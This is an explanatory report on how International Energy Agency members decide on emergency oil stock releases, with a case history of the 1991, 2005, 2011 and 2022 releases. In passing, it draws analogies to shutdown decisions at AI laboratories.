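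The IEA (2007), in a handbook on its members' emergency systems, calls oil sharing a "relatively cumbersome tool" that bypasses the market, and notes that members had never used it. Oil markets had changed since 1974, and by the mid-1990s most international trade had moved to the spot market. Extra oil released in one country could ease prices in others without an official deciding where each cargo should go.

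### Consultation in a day or two

The 1984 procedure required at least one Board meeting and a consultation among governments before a release. In October 2002 the Board approved a faster procedure, the Initial Contingency Response Plan. Like the plan members had prepared for the 1991 Gulf War, it uses a notice from the Executive Director and a start within 15 days. Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, a blog, reposted a description of the 2002 procedure that appears to come from the IEA.

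1. In the early hours of a disruption, the secretariat sends every member country a preliminary assessment.
2. If the Executive Director thinks that the situation warrants a collective action, he or she issues a fuller assessment and proposes a volume of oil for the first 30 days.
3. The director and the deputy director consult the governments' representatives on the Board directly.
4. If members agree, or do not object within a set period, the director issues a notice of activation and a press release.
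5. Members report on a standard form what they intend to contribute, and begin to carry it out within 15 days of the notice.

The Board may meet to review the situation some days after the director's assessment, when the action may already have begun. In 2005, the Board met after the activation and decided to maintain the release, MarineLink reported. According to the IEA's handbook, governments with capitals across 16 time zones had agreed on that release in about ten hours. In its current guidance, the IEA expects consultation to take longer, "a couple of days".

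After the 2005 decision, most countries took another two to seven days to settle the details of their contributions and complete their own legal steps. Delivering the oil could then take one day to three weeks, or up to six weeks for a country that stored much of its oil abroad.

### The two routes compared

The discretionary route lets IEA governments agree case by case on a joint response to an actual or imminent disruption, without requiring it to reach a numerical threshold. The Executive Director assesses the disruption and proposes a response. If governments agree or do not object, each carries out its part under its own law.

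| | Treaty trigger | Discretionary route |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A loss of 7 or 12 per cent of the group's consumption, or more than 7 per cent for one country | No number; governments judge whether the disruption is serious enough |
| First step | The secretariat must make a finding | The director may propose an action |
| Default | Measures go ahead unless the Board stops them | Nothing happens without a proposal; after one, silence counts as consent |
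| Vote | A special majority to stop the measures | Unanimity, softened by abstentions and opt-outs |
| Measures | Fixed cuts in consumption, and oil sharing | Any mix that governments choose, usually a release of stocks |
| Bindingness | Legal obligations under the treaty | Depends on the decision; each government chooses how to contribute |

Silence from governments helps a proposal under both routes, but a single objection carries more weight under the contingency plan. Under the 2022 voting figures, it takes 23 of 30 countries to stop a group measure that follows from a finding. The director proceeds under the contingency plan "in the absence of adverse reactions", so one government that objects can at least delay the notice.

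Discretionary decisions vary more in how binding they are than the table can show. The Board declared its 1979 action non-binding, while its Gulf War plan set a specific number of barrels for each country.

### Whether a release needs unanimity

According to the IEA's overview of its structure, activating the treaty's emergency measures requires unanimity. That appears to contradict Article 19, under which the measures need no vote once the secretariat has made a finding.

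The two rules apply to different decisions. Articles 22 and 61 require unanimity for measures and obligations that the treaty does not already contain. A coordinated stock release on its own is such a measure, so a binding decision to make one must be unanimous. The overview is right about the releases governments have made in practice, but its wording does not accurately describe the measures already in the treaty. The IEA records the Board's January 1991 decision as unanimous, which fits this explanation.

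Under Article 62, a decision can be unanimous even if some countries abstain. Article 61 also allows a unanimous decision to exempt one or more countries, or to bind them only under certain conditions. A government that lacks suitable stocks, or the legal power to release them quickly, can therefore let the others proceed without promising anything itself.

One vote against would still block a decision that binds everyone, but the other members could release their own stocks, since they do not need the Board's permission to use oil they control. A joint AI laboratory could not easily divide a decision this way. If its owners disagree about shutting down a shared model, those in favour cannot shut down only their part of it.

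### What governments still agree beforehand

Much of a release is ready before a crisis begins, even though the decision to make one is not.

- Members hold the stocks, and have national laws that allow them to release the oil.
- A country's share of a release generally follows its share of the group's oil consumption, although the IEA (2013) adds that each takes part "according to national circumstances". If members agree on 60 million barrels, a country with 10 per cent of consumption would contribute about 6 million.
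- Standard forms exist for reporting emergency data and for telling the secretariat what a country will contribute.
- The director knows whom to call in each government, and oil companies advise through the Industry Advisory Board. The IEA also has energy security hotlines to its association countries, which include China and India.
- Regular exercises test the system. In one type, the secretariat emails governments an invented crisis and a proposed response without warning, and they usually have 24 hours to react. Another brings delegates to Paris to practise carrying out the contingency plan.

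When a crisis begins, governments therefore already have a formula for dividing up a release and a procedure for agreeing to one, but they still have to decide whether to act, how much oil to release and when to stop.

### Flexibility and its costs

The 1979 oil crisis is the best argument for discretion. The trigger measured the volume of oil lost, but the damage came largely from higher prices, which depended on how buyers reacted. An AI laboratory could have the same problem if it tied a shutdown to a single measure, such as the amount of data leaving its network, because the theft of one small file might matter more than a large leak of routine records. Discretion also lets governments match the response to the cause. After a hurricane damages refineries, for example, they can release petrol and diesel instead of crude oil.

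A published threshold might also encourage speculation. If traders knew that governments would act at a 7 per cent loss, they could buy oil as the loss approached that level, hoping to sell before the response lowered prices. Companies might hoard oil because they expected compulsory sharing. But traders can also speculate when governments have discretion, by betting on whether they will agree to release oil and how much. It is not obvious whether a threshold or discretion does more harm.

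The main argument against discretion is that governments may act too late or not at all, a doubt GAO raised in 1989, before the first release. In January 1987 members' readily usable emergency stocks equalled 76 days of their combined net imports, but nine countries had 51 days or fewer and two had none. An American proposal to require 90 days of such stocks from every member had won little support, partly because of the cost. Fifteen countries practised early drawdown in a 1988 test. GAO thought this increased confidence that they could release stocks but did not necessarily show that they would. Another GAO report noted that governments might avoid strict measures early in a crisis because voters would dislike them.

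The six releases since then show that governments are willing to use their stocks, but not that they act whenever they should, because the list includes only the releases they agreed on.

Political pressure can also push governments towards a release. Releasing oil is more popular than rationing it, and a government may want to do so mainly to make petrol cheaper. In December 1980 ministers openly aimed to remove market pressures that were raising prices, whereas the IEA now states that its emergency system "is not a tool for price intervention". Replacing lost oil is hard to distinguish from managing the price when a shortage does its damage through the price. Without a threshold, governments have to judge the difference each time, often while voters are complaining about the cost of fuel.

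## How the secretariat assesses a disruption, and who may act alone

When a disruption begins, the secretariat estimates how much oil the market will lack, for how long, and how much of the gap other suppliers will fill. It may have little time to do this, because consultation on whether to act can take as little as 24 hours, according to the IEA (2012).

The size of the initial loss has been a poor guide to whether members act. At their peaks, Iraq's suspension of exports in 2001 removed 2.1 million barrels a day, the Venezuelan oil strike of 2002 to 2003 removed 2.6 million, and the war in Iraq in 2003 removed 2.3 million. Members took no collective action over any of them. They did release stocks after the American hurricanes of 2005 and the Libyan disruption of 2011, which removed only 1.5 and 1.6 million barrels a day.

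The IEA says it also considers how long a disruption will probably last and how much oil other producers can add. The type of damage matters too. The 2005 hurricanes damaged refineries, and extra crude from abroad cannot replace lost refining capacity. These factors can justify treating a small loss as more serious than a large one, so the peak figures alone cannot show whether governments judged the five cases consistently.

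### From the gross loss to a proposed release

The IEA's descriptions of the assessment list the factors the secretariat considers but give no formula for combining them. The following example, in which all figures are invented, shows one way to combine them.

Suppose a war closes an export terminal that normally ships 2.5 million barrels a day. The secretariat first estimates the gross loss, which is the oil the event takes off the market, before counting any replacement supply. A proposal under the 2002 procedure covers the first 30 days, so if the terminal will probably stay closed for at least that long, the gross loss is 75 million barrels.

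The secretariat then subtracts the output that other producers can add at short notice. This depends on their willingness as well as their spare capacity, so the IEA consults producer governments and OPEC. Suppose the producers promise an extra 0.9 million barrels a day, arriving from day 11. Over the remaining 20 days this comes to 18 million barrels, which reduces the gap to 57 million.

Commercial stocks, which companies hold for their ordinary business, can fill part of the remaining gap. Suppose companies have more oil than they usually need at this time of year, and the secretariat expects them to sell 12 million barrels of the surplus. That leaves a gap of 45 million barrels, or an average of 1.5 million a day. The season matters because companies filling their tanks for the winter may be unwilling to sell anything.

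The Industry Advisory Board, a group of oil company representatives, can comment on these estimates. Its members may know, for example, which refineries can process a different type of crude. The secretariat then judges whether the disruption is large enough to affect global energy markets significantly. If world production is 100 million barrels a day, the gross loss in this example is 2.5 per cent, far below the treaty trigger, but buyers could still scramble for cargoes.

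If the secretariat thinks the effect would be serious, the Executive Director might recommend a release of 45 million barrels over 30 days. A country that accounts for 8 per cent of members' oil consumption would have a share of 3.6 million barrels, even if none of its imports came through the closed terminal.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, the terminal loses the same 2.5 million barrels a day in every case.

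| Assumption | Gap over 30 days (million barrels) | Share of a country with 8 per cent of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | 3.6 |
| Companies keep their stocks for the winter | 57 | 4.6 |
| Other producers add nothing | 63 | 5.0 |
| Companies and producers both add nothing | 75 | 6.0 |
| The terminal reopens after 10 days, and producers cancel their increase | 13 | 1.0 |

In the last case the director might propose no release, because much of the oil could arrive after the terminal had reopened. In the others, the director could recommend releasing more than the gap in order to reassure buyers, or less if members planned to cut their consumption.

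Countries outside the IEA can also change the calculation. During major disruptions, the IEA asks large consumers such as China and India whether they could supply oil or stop adding to their own stocks. If one of them postpones buying 5 million barrels for storage, the market has as much extra oil as it would from a release of 5 million barrels.

### Why price is not a criterion

A shortage usually raises the price of oil, but the IEA does not officially treat high prices as a reason to act. It explains that prices can rise for other reasons, and that a release is meant to offset a physical shortage. If a booming economy pushes up the price while supplies are normal, a release would use up oil that members might need in a real interruption.

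Stocks are also too small to hold down a price for years. At the end of 2011, members' governments and stockholding agencies held 1.5 billion barrels. A release of 2 million barrels a day would have emptied those stocks in a little over two years, and the causes of a long price rise might have lasted longer.

Governments still care a great deal about price, as their response in 1980 showed. The 1984 decision requires the Governing Board to consider the state of the oil markets and the world economy, and the Board could hardly assess either without looking at prices. The official rule is best understood as excluding releases in response to a price rise without an actual or threatened loss of supply.

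### The data behind the assessment

Articles 25 to 36 of the treaty, in the text on Likumi.lv, require members to establish a permanent information system, which the secretariat runs. Its general section covers the oil market and the companies in it, including their finances, investments, production, stocks, costs and prices. Its special section covers the information needed in an emergency:

- oil consumption and supply
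- levels of emergency stocks
- measures to restrain demand
- the availability of tankers and other transport
- current and projected international supply and demand

The secretariat must use this information to survey supply and consumption continuously, for the whole group and for each country. It should therefore have a fairly recent picture of the market when a crisis begins.

The secretariat gets company figures through governments, and the treaty gives it no direct power to demand them from companies. Each government must ensure that the oil companies in its territory report to it, and must pass the information to the secretariat. For the general section, governments leave out commercially sensitive details such as individual sales and customer lists. That exclusion does not apply to the special section, for which governments must supply everything the secretariat needs for emergency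 measures to work. The whole system must protect confidentiality.

Ordinary monthly figures arrive too slowly for a crisis, so Article 34 provides for accelerated reporting. The IEA developed two emergency forms, Questionnaires A and B, to collect detailed supply data. The Board's 1981 decision allows the Executive Director to activate them without a vote, as the director did at the start of the Gulf crisis in 1990.

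A legal duty to report has not always produced usable data. In 1981 the Board introduced another monthly form, Questionnaire C, so that the secretariat could follow smaller disruptions without activating the emergency forms. According to the IEA's history, the data were never accurate and consistent enough, and the agency abandoned the form in 1993 after several attempts to improve it.

Advice from oil companies raises a different problem, because competitors that share information about supplies may break competition law. In the 1970s some companies delayed joining the IEA's preparations until Washington and Brussels offered them protection. The US Congress gave them a defence against antitrust claims in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, but it has to renew that defence every few years. The defence nearly expired during the Gulf crisis of 1990 to 1991 before Congress renewed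 it. Companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome, since a release may reduce the value of the oil they hold, so the secretariat has good reason to check their advice against other sources.

### Exercises since 2002

The secretariat has held its exercises, one by email and one in Paris, every two years since 2002. The email exercise also checks that governments can supply emergency data.

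Officials from member and partner countries take part, along with the European Commission and members of the Industry Advisory Board. The IEA also held joint exercises with Thailand in 2009, India in 2012 and China in 2015, because these countries' decisions affect the same market. Member countries review one another's emergency systems every five years.

Exercises like these can reveal an out-of-date contact list or a ministry that cannot find its stock figures. They are less useful for predicting a political decision, because a delegate who releases oil in a simulation does not have to defend the choice to a finance minister or to voters.

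### What the Executive Director may do alone

The treaty describes the Executive Director's job only briefly. According to the IEA's history, the only task the treaty assigns to the director by name is to submit a draft budget. The rest of the director's authority comes from the secretariat's functions, the Board's decisions and the ordinary practice of international organisations.

In a disruption, the director can do several things without a vote of the Board:

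- direct the assessment and activate the emergency questionnaires
- start consultations with governments, after first speaking to the chairs of the standing groups on emergencies and the oil market
- recommend a collective action and a volume of oil
- explain the situation to the public

The director also leads the staff who decide whether to make a finding under the treaty trigger. The IEA's history calls this an "unprecedented power" for the head of such an agency, because a finding can set off binding measures. But the Board's chairman, who comes from a member government, decides whether to convene the Board under the 1984 procedure.

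The power to speak in public matters because buyers who fear a shortage can make it worse by hoarding. During the Gulf crisis the Board gave the director the task of publishing information about the oil market to reduce "public apprehension and misunderstanding". The IEA also believes that emergency stocks can help prevent panic even if members do not release them. A credible statement that governments are ready to act could therefore calm buyers before members release any oil, but a careless warning could alarm them.

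None of these powers allows the director to order a release, because even a notice of activation under the 2002 plan requires governments to consent or stay silent.

### Whether the Board could delegate the decision

To save time, the Board might want to authorize the director in advance to order a release. Article 51(3) allows the Board, by majority vote, to delegate any of its functions to "any other organ of the Agency". Whether that could include the director depends on what counts as an organ.

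Article 49 lists the organs as the Governing Board, the Management Committee and four standing groups. It separately mentions a secretariat that assists these organs, and Article 59 makes the director and staff responsible to them. The secretariat is therefore not an organ, so the Board cannot use Article 51(3) to delegate its decisions to the director. Article 52 supports this reading, because it makes decisions binding on members only if they come from the Board or from an organ to which the Board has delegated the power.

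Article 60, however, requires the secretariat to carry out "any other function assigned to it by the Governing Board". The Board used this kind of authority in January 1991, when it adopted a contingency plan for 2.5 million barrels a day and made the director responsible for activating it. The director activated the plan on 17 January. Governments had already agreed on the amount of oil and their own contributions, so the director was putting the Board's decision into effect.

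The 1991 case shows that the Board can let the director start a plan it has already approved. It does not settle whether the Board could also let the director decide how much oil members must release. Article 60 is broad enough for someone to argue that it could, but Article 52 makes it doubtful that such a decision would bind governments.

The Board could also create a new organ, which Article 49(2) allows it to do by majority. The article does not state who must sit on such an organ, so its wording does not rule out one that consists only of the director. But every organ that the treaty lists has representatives of all the members, and the permanent committees that the Board had added by 1994 were also open to all members. A one-person organ would break sharply with that practice.

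The Board has rarely delegated its decisions. In 1976 it made the most far-reaching delegation in the IEA's history, which concerned the treaty's system for sharing oil. If voluntary cooperation by oil companies proved insufficient, an emergency group under the Standing Group on Emergency Questions could decide that governments must order companies to supply oil. Its decision would bind the governments concerned without another Board vote. Members have never activated the sharing system, so the group has never used this power. Still, when the Board wanted a quick and binding decision, it gave the power to a specialised group of members rather than to the Executive Director.

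### Governments and their own stocks

Member governments, unlike the director, can release oil on their own authority. They may do so when, for example, a storm closes a port or an accident stops a refinery, and they only have to inform the secretariat.

The main international limit is the duty to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. A country that imports 1 million barrels a day and has 120 days of cover can release 30 million barrels and still comply. South Korea's cover in March 2026 was more than twice the minimum, so it could have released over half of its stocks and still complied.

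The release method depends on who holds the oil. A government may need to sell its own oil by tender, but it can release company stocks by temporarily lowering the amount companies must hold.

Acting alone is less useful in a worldwide shortage. Oil trades internationally, so when one country adds to the supply, buyers everywhere benefit but only that country runs down its reserves. In the earlier example, the country with a share of 3.6 million barrels would fill only 8 per cent of the gap if nobody joined it. It might prefer to wait for others to release their oil first, and if every government did the same, no oil would be released. Consultation among IEA members helps to overcome this problem because each government can see what the others will contribute.

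### The American President and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve

The United States has enough oil in its Strategic Petroleum Reserve to affect the world market by itself, and American law gives the decision to release it to one person, the President. Under section 161 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the Secretary of Energy may draw down and sell oil from the reserve if the President finds that a severe energy supply interruption or the country's obligations under the international energy program require it. The President does not need a vote in Congress or the agreement of other IEA members.

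Under the Act, the President determines whether a national energy shortage is a severe interruption. The shortage must be an emergency of significant scope and duration, threaten major harm to national safety or the economy, and result from an interruption in imported or domestic oil supplies, from sabotage or from an act of God.

Section 161 also recognises a severe interruption when an emergency has significantly reduced supply and caused a severe increase in the price of petroleum products that is likely to do major harm to the national economy. Price is therefore a formal criterion in American law, although a price rise without a loss of supply is not enough. A President could lawfully justify a release partly by the price of petrol even if the IEA described the same release purely as a response to lost supply.

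For a less serious shortage, the President can authorise a smaller sale of up to 30 million barrels over no more than 60 days. The shortage must be significant in scope or duration, or likely to become so, and the sale must directly and significantly help to prevent or reduce the shortage's effects. Thirty million barrels would cover two thirds of the 45 million barrel gap in the earlier example, so one government could use this lesser power to supply much of the oil that a collective action would.

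Neither the Act nor the IEA's 1984 decision defines "severe" or "significant" by a percentage. The President can therefore decide alone whether a disruption is serious enough to justify releasing American oil, while IEA members have to make that kind of judgement together.

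## The five releases from 1991 to 2022

IEA members made that judgement together, and released stocks, five times between 1991 and 2022. Twice they decided within a week of the event that caused the disruption. The other three decisions took between five weeks and five and a half months. Voting was never the main source of delay. In 2011, for example, governments argued for almost four months about whether to act, then approved a specific proposal in two days.

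| Release | Disruption | Proposal | Decision | First oil | Volume | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990; air war begins, 17 January 1991 | By 11 January | Plan adopted 11 January, activated 17 January | Due by 1 February | 2.5 million barrels a day, about a fifth from measures other than stocks | Unanimous |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina, 29 August | By 2 September | 2 September | Shipments due in the United States about two weeks later | 60 million barrels | Unanimous |
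| 2011 | Libyan exports stop, late February | 21 June | 23 June | Expected about 1 July | 60 million barrels | Unanimous, with Germany and Italy reluctant |
| March 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February | By 1 March | 1 March | Varied by country | 62.7 million barrels | Unanimous |
| April 2022 | The same invasion | By 1 April | 1 April | Spread over six months | 120 million barrels | Unanimous |

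The volumes are what governments offered, and buyers did not always take all of it. In 1991 the United States offered more than 4 million tonnes of crude (roughly 30 million barrels), and Germany's stockholding agency offered 650,000 tonnes of refined products. Buyers took about half of each. Peter Huggins, an IEA official quoted in the organization's history, thought the offer mattered more than the deliveries, because it assured traders that there was enough oil.

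### 1991: a plan tied to the outbreak of war

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the United Nations embargo four days later, took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market. About two thirds of the loss fell on IEA countries. On 9 August 1990 the Governing Board concluded that other producers and high stocks could cover the loss, so the emergency system was not needed. The Board kept to that view all autumn, although the average price of members' oil imports rose from about $16 a barrel in July to $34 in October.

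In September the Board recommended that each member government take every decision it would need for an immediate release, and by December all of them had done so. The UN Security Council had meanwhile given Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. On 11 January the Board adopted a plan for use "in the event of hostilities in the Gulf".

Under the plan, the United States promised 1,125,000 barrels a day, Japan 350,000 and Germany 187,000. Spain promised 62,000 and Sweden 21,000, entirely by restraining demand. Finland, France and Iceland joined the plan although they did not yet belong to the IEA.

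Executive Director Helga Steeg activated the plan on 17 January, the day the air war began, after a long round of telephone calls to the participants. The Board met on 28 January and kept the plan in force, then ended it on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

This is the closest the IEA has come to using a trigger agreed beforehand. The condition was an event anyone could see, so nobody had to estimate a percentage loss. The plan was still not fully automatic, because the director first had to consult governments and judge that it was needed.

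The Board also had an unusually easy forecast to make, because it wrote the plan for one particular war, four days before the deadline after which that war was likely to start. The treaty trigger, by contrast, has to cover any large loss at any time. The IEA made similar preparations for the year 2000, when governments feared widespread computer failures and knew almost exactly when they might happen. According to the IEA's 2005 fact sheet, the Board adopted response plans in advance and the secretariat kept an emergency team ready over the new year.

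Critics thought the release came far too late. Oil & Gas Journal's *What IEA Has Told the Oil Market* (1991) argued that the time to act had been September and October 1990, when fear of further losses was cutting demand by 1.2 million barrels a day. By January Saudi Arabia and others had replaced the lost exports, and companies' stocks had not fallen as they usually do at that time of year. The editorial concluded that traders could not count on emergency stocks "unless and until bombs fall".

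Huggins defended the delay by saying that before the war there had been no actual or imminent shortage, only fear of one. But there was no actual shortage on 17 January either. Steeg told the press that day that markets were "comfortably supplied", and justified the release as a precaution against panic and a possible temporary shortfall. That leaves the question of why a possible loss justified a release in January but not in October. The best explanation is probably that war put Saudi oilfields at much greater risk, and the Board wanted full stocks in case they were hit. Still, tying the plan to the outbreak of war made it quick to start but meant that it came after much of the economic damage.

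### 2005: four days after a hurricane

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on 29 August 2005. The market lost 1.5 million barrels a day of oil production and 2 million barrels a day of refining capacity, according to the IEA's figures at the time. On Friday 2 September, the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, said on television that the United States had asked the IEA for a release and that members were discussing 2 million barrels a day for 30 days (Rising, 2005, *U.S. Said to Seek Release of Oil Reserves*). At 7 p.m. that day in Paris, Executive Director Claude Mandil announced a release of that size, with the support of all 26 members.

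The 2002 contingency plan helped members decide within hours, and the IEA had already called Japan's ministry when Schröder spoke. The case was also easy to judge. The damage had already happened and was widely shown on television. The United States, the IEA's largest member, was asking for help and could describe its own losses. Schröder spoke of a "historical duty" to help the United States because of its support after the Second World War. The major producers and OPEC's president had also promised more oil, but extra crude could not make up for damaged refineries, so members had little reason to wait to see how much arrived.

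South Korea decided the next day to release 96,000 barrels a day, according to Scoop's *Korea to release oil to help cope with Hurricane*. The IEA announced that the pledges totalled 2.1 million barrels a day, 94 per cent of it from stocks and just over half from North America. American officials expected shipments from abroad could take two weeks to arrive, according to CSP Daily News' *26 nations release reserves*.

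IEA members released stocks after Katrina but not after Hurricane Ivan in 2004, most likely because Katrina's damage to refineries threatened a shortage of petrol. On 9 September the IEA estimated that Katrina would reduce oil production by 55 million barrels by the end of the year, about as much as Ivan had, according to Mail & Guardian's *Katrina oil shock 'severe' but damage repairable* (2005). Under a rule that counted only barrels of lost crude, the IEA would have treated the two storms alike.

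Members were slower to end the release than to start it. By the time the Board met on 15 September, the United States had said that it had enough fuel to recover, as Reuters' *International Energy Agency Reviews Its Emergency Oil Aid to the USA* (2005) noted. The Board continued the release but did not extend it beyond 30 days. Mandil formally ended the action on 22 December, by which time governments had supplied nearly all the oil they had promised, according to the IEA.

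### 2011: four months of argument over Libya

Civil war cut off Libya's oil exports in late February 2011. *Traders abuzz at timing of U.S.-led oil talks, price swings* (Sheppard and Schneyer, 2011) and *Lessons Learned From the 2011 Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* (Clayton, 2012) reconstruct what happened next.

- **March:** American officials began to lobby other members for a release, and met "nothing but resistance".
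- **Late April:** Talks began among the 28 member countries and within the secretariat.
- **19 May:** The Governing Board met, and the IEA urged OPEC to produce more and hinted that members might use their stocks.
- **8 June:** OPEC's members failed to agree on an increase.
- **17 June:** President Barack Obama authorised a request for a feasibility study, as did Britain, Japan and South Korea.
- **20 June:** The United States asked the secretariat to prepare a plan.
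- **21 June:** The secretariat sent a plan to all members and gave them 48 hours to reply.
- **23 June:** Every member had approved the plan by midday, and the IEA announced it three hours later.

The IEA explained why it had waited in a list of questions and answers that Dow Jones Newswires (2011) reprinted. When Libya's exports stopped, many European refineries had closed for seasonal maintenance, so they needed less crude than usual. By June they were starting up again for the summer, when people drive more, and OPEC had just declined to make up the lost supply. The war in Libya had by then kept 132 million barrels off the market. The IEA calculated that the market would need an extra 2 million barrels a day over the summer. This was more than the 1.5 million that Libya had stopped supplying, because companies had been running down their own stocks.

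Some of the delay came from the search for another solution. American and Saudi officials discussed a swap in which the United States would send low-sulphur oil from its reserve to Europe, and Saudi Arabia would refill the reserve with cheaper, high-sulphur oil. They gave up the idea partly because Saudi Arabia would not discount its oil.

The delay also made the release look like an attempt to push down the price of petrol. Western economies were weak, oil had passed $125 a barrel in April, and an American presidential election was approaching. An analyst at the bank Standard Chartered thought the release suggested that the IEA wanted prices "to move decisively lower" (energia.gr, *IEA may have strayed from mission in oil stock release*). A European diplomat said that the stocks existed to deal with disruptions and that "it's not the case this time" (Boselli, 2011, *IEA's move meant to send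 a shock wave to the market*).

The IEA replied that its action was "not about price" and was meant to keep the market supplied while the economy was fragile. In its July report, it called judging the release by particular price levels "blinkered", but defended the release by citing the risk of a damaging price surge later in the year.

The critics overstated their case, because Libya's low-sulphur oil was missing and crude stocks in Europe had fallen well below their seasonal norm by March. But the IEA's denial was too simple, because a shortage does much of its damage by raising prices.

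The delay also increased the risk of a leak, because 28 governments had to keep their talks secret for two months. Oil prices fell by almost 10 per cent within hours on 5 May and sharply again on 15 June, before any public decision. Many traders suspected a leak, though Sheppard and Schneyer found no evidence that officials had knowingly revealed the plan. Clayton adds that a release in March or April might have slowed the rise in prices to $125.

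The vote was unanimous, but some members were reluctant. SweetCrudeReports' *Germany, Italy resist second IEA oil release* (2011) quotes a French official who said in July that Germany and Italy had been "not much in favour" of the release and would probably resist another. Italy had long-standing ties with Libya, and analysts thought Germany's strong economy made it less worried about expensive oil. Neither government blocked the release, but their doubts soon became public, which made the threat of another less credible. The IEA finished its 30-day review in July and did not seek a second release.

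Twelve countries offered oil, and the United States provided just over half. The American government invited bids for its oil on 24 June, with a deadline of 29 June, according to Petroleum News. American law reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels. Too few of these were available to move cargoes of that size, so officials also had to grant 52 exemptions, and buyers used only one American ship.

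Buyers took all of the American crude, but it is much less clear how much companies in other countries added. Governments there had mostly lowered the amount of stock that companies had to hold. Clayton points out that European refiners already held more refined products than the rules required and were making little or no money on them. A lower requirement gave them no new reason to sell. The IEA argued that companies would still use the extra flexibility over the following months.

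### 2022: two releases after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Ministers from IEA member countries met on 1 March and agreed to release 60 million barrels, which became 62.7 million once countries had confirmed their shares.

Members acted without waiting for a measured loss of supply, because they expected banks, shippers and buyers to avoid Russian oil. Young explains in *Consumers Hit Back at Russia's Invasion of Ukraine as Oil Exports Diminish* that governments had not yet imposed sanctions aimed at Russia's energy exports, and that the American and British bans on Russian oil came a week later. By 9 March a trade publication was reporting that Russia's oil exports had fallen by a third. In August 1990 and the spring of 2011, governments decided to wait after oil had already stopped flowing, but in 2022 they acted before most of the loss had occurred.

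On 31 March President Joe Biden announced that the United States would release an average of 1 million barrels a day for six months, or about 180 million barrels. On 1 April the IEA's members agreed on a second collective action without fixing its size, and on 7 April the agency confirmed a total of 120 million barrels over six months. The United States supplied half of that and counted those 60 million barrels towards the 180 million it had already announced.

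| Source of the oil | Millions of barrels |
|---|---|
| First collective action, all members | 62.7 |
| Second collective action, United States | 60 |
| Second collective action, other members | 60 |
| American release outside the IEA's total | 120 |
| Total | 302.7 |

The two collective actions therefore total 182.7 million barrels. Adding Biden's 180 million to that figure would count 60 million barrels twice. The April decision clearly added the 60 million barrels from the other members, but the United States had already promised its own share.

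The April 2022 release is a poor test of how fast the IEA can decide. Members agreed one day after Biden's announcement, but the United States, which had the largest reserve, had already chosen to act, and the others only had to decide whether to join it.

### Disruptions without a release

The refusals are harder to study than the releases because they are seldom recorded in a public decision. The Board's conclusion of August 1990 is an exception. Usually an outsider cannot tell whether the Executive Director proposed a release that governments turned down, or never proposed one.

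Between late 2002 and early 2003, a strike in Venezuela, unrest in Nigeria and the war in Iraq disrupted supplies in quick succession, while companies' stocks were low. The secretariat continuously assessed the situation and shared its findings with members, the oil industry and important countries outside the IEA. It was ready to support oil producers' efforts, according to the 2005 fact sheet, but members released no stocks. The fact sheet presents this as a success for the system and suggests that traders were reassured by the stocks. That is plausible, though the same could be claimed of any crisis that passed without a release.

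The attack on Abqaiq in Saudi Arabia is a more striking case. On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit the country's main oil processing plant and one of its largest fields, stopping about 5.7 million barrels a day of production, slightly more than the peak loss during the Iranian revolution. IEA members took no collective action. The IEA said it was watching events and that markets were well supplied, with ample commercial stocks. Saudi Arabia kept up most of its exports by drawing on its own stocks, and repaired enough of the damage to restore output within weeks.

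The Abqaiq attack is a good argument for discretion. A trigger that measured only the size of the initial loss would have set off an emergency response to a disruption that ended before much of the released oil could have arrived. It is less certain that governments judged the risk well, because they could not have known on the first day that repairs would be so quick or that no second attack would follow.

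The same caution applies to Libya. In May 2011, anyone looking at the IEA's record would have counted that disruption as another refusal, because members had gone three months without releasing stocks.

### What the releases did to prices

The effect of a release on the price of oil is hard to separate from the effect of whatever caused the release. In January 1991 the air war and the IEA's plan began on the same day, and the price slumped. The IEA's own group of experts later concluded that early military success had been decisive and that the plan had also done a good deal to calm the market. Oil & Gas Journal thought the plan had contributed little. Comparing prices before and after that day cannot show which view is right, because traders were reacting to both pieces of news at once.

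Clayton's analysis of 2011 is more informative. He first compared the price of Brent crude, an international benchmark, before and after the announcement. The price fell by 6 per cent on the day and another 2 per cent the next, but by the first week of July it was $4 a barrel higher than at the close on announcement day. Share prices rose and the dollar weakened in the meantime, so the rebound does not prove that the release failed. The fall on the day is also an imperfect measure of the release's effect, because Brent had started to drop some hours before the announcement, as word of a press conference spread.

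He then looked at the gaps between the prices of different oils, which general economic news affects much less than the prices themselves. Brent, like Libya's oil but unlike Dubai crude, is low in sulphur. The gap between Brent and Dubai prices widened when Libya's exports stopped and largely closed in the second half of the year. The release probably helped to close it, but so did low-sulphur oil from elsewhere.

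The premium that buyers paid for immediate delivery is better evidence, because it almost disappeared when the IEA announced the release and returned once governments had delivered the oil. The state of the economy can't easily explain that timing.

Trade flows changed as well. The American oil stayed in the United States, so refiners there needed fewer imports, and West African cargoes that would have gone to them became available to Europe. On this evidence the release eased a particular shortage for a few months. Clayton did not calculate what oil would have cost without it, and he thought broader forces had more to do with the fall in prices later that year. He notes that a drop in world demand of only half a million barrels a day, if it lasted two years, would outweigh the release. Such a drop would total 365 million barrels, six times what members had offered.

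A release can even raise the price of oil for later delivery. Traders expect governments to buy oil to refill their stocks, and may take the release as a sign that producers have little spare capacity. A week after the 2011 announcement, oil for delivery after January 2012 cost more than it had before. In March 2022 there was little sign of even a temporary fall. Oil was already above $100 a barrel, and Young observes that the release, which was less than one day of world supply, did little to calm the market.

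### Why some decisions were fast

Better procedures explain only a small part of the difference in speed. Members had the same contingency plan in 2011 as in 2005. Once they had a proposal, they approved it in about two days, but the plan could not shorten the months before the proposal.

A sudden and obvious event is not enough to trigger a release either. After the invasion of Kuwait, members waited more than five months before releasing any stocks.

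In the slow cases, other producers might have filled the gap, and some governments will want to wait when there is a real chance that the problem will go away. Other producers did fill the gap in 1990, so the Board had reason to be patient. In 2011 members waited for an OPEC meeting that ended without agreement. By contrast, extra crude could not repair the refineries that Katrina had damaged, and in March 2022 several large producers were already struggling to pump as much as they had planned.

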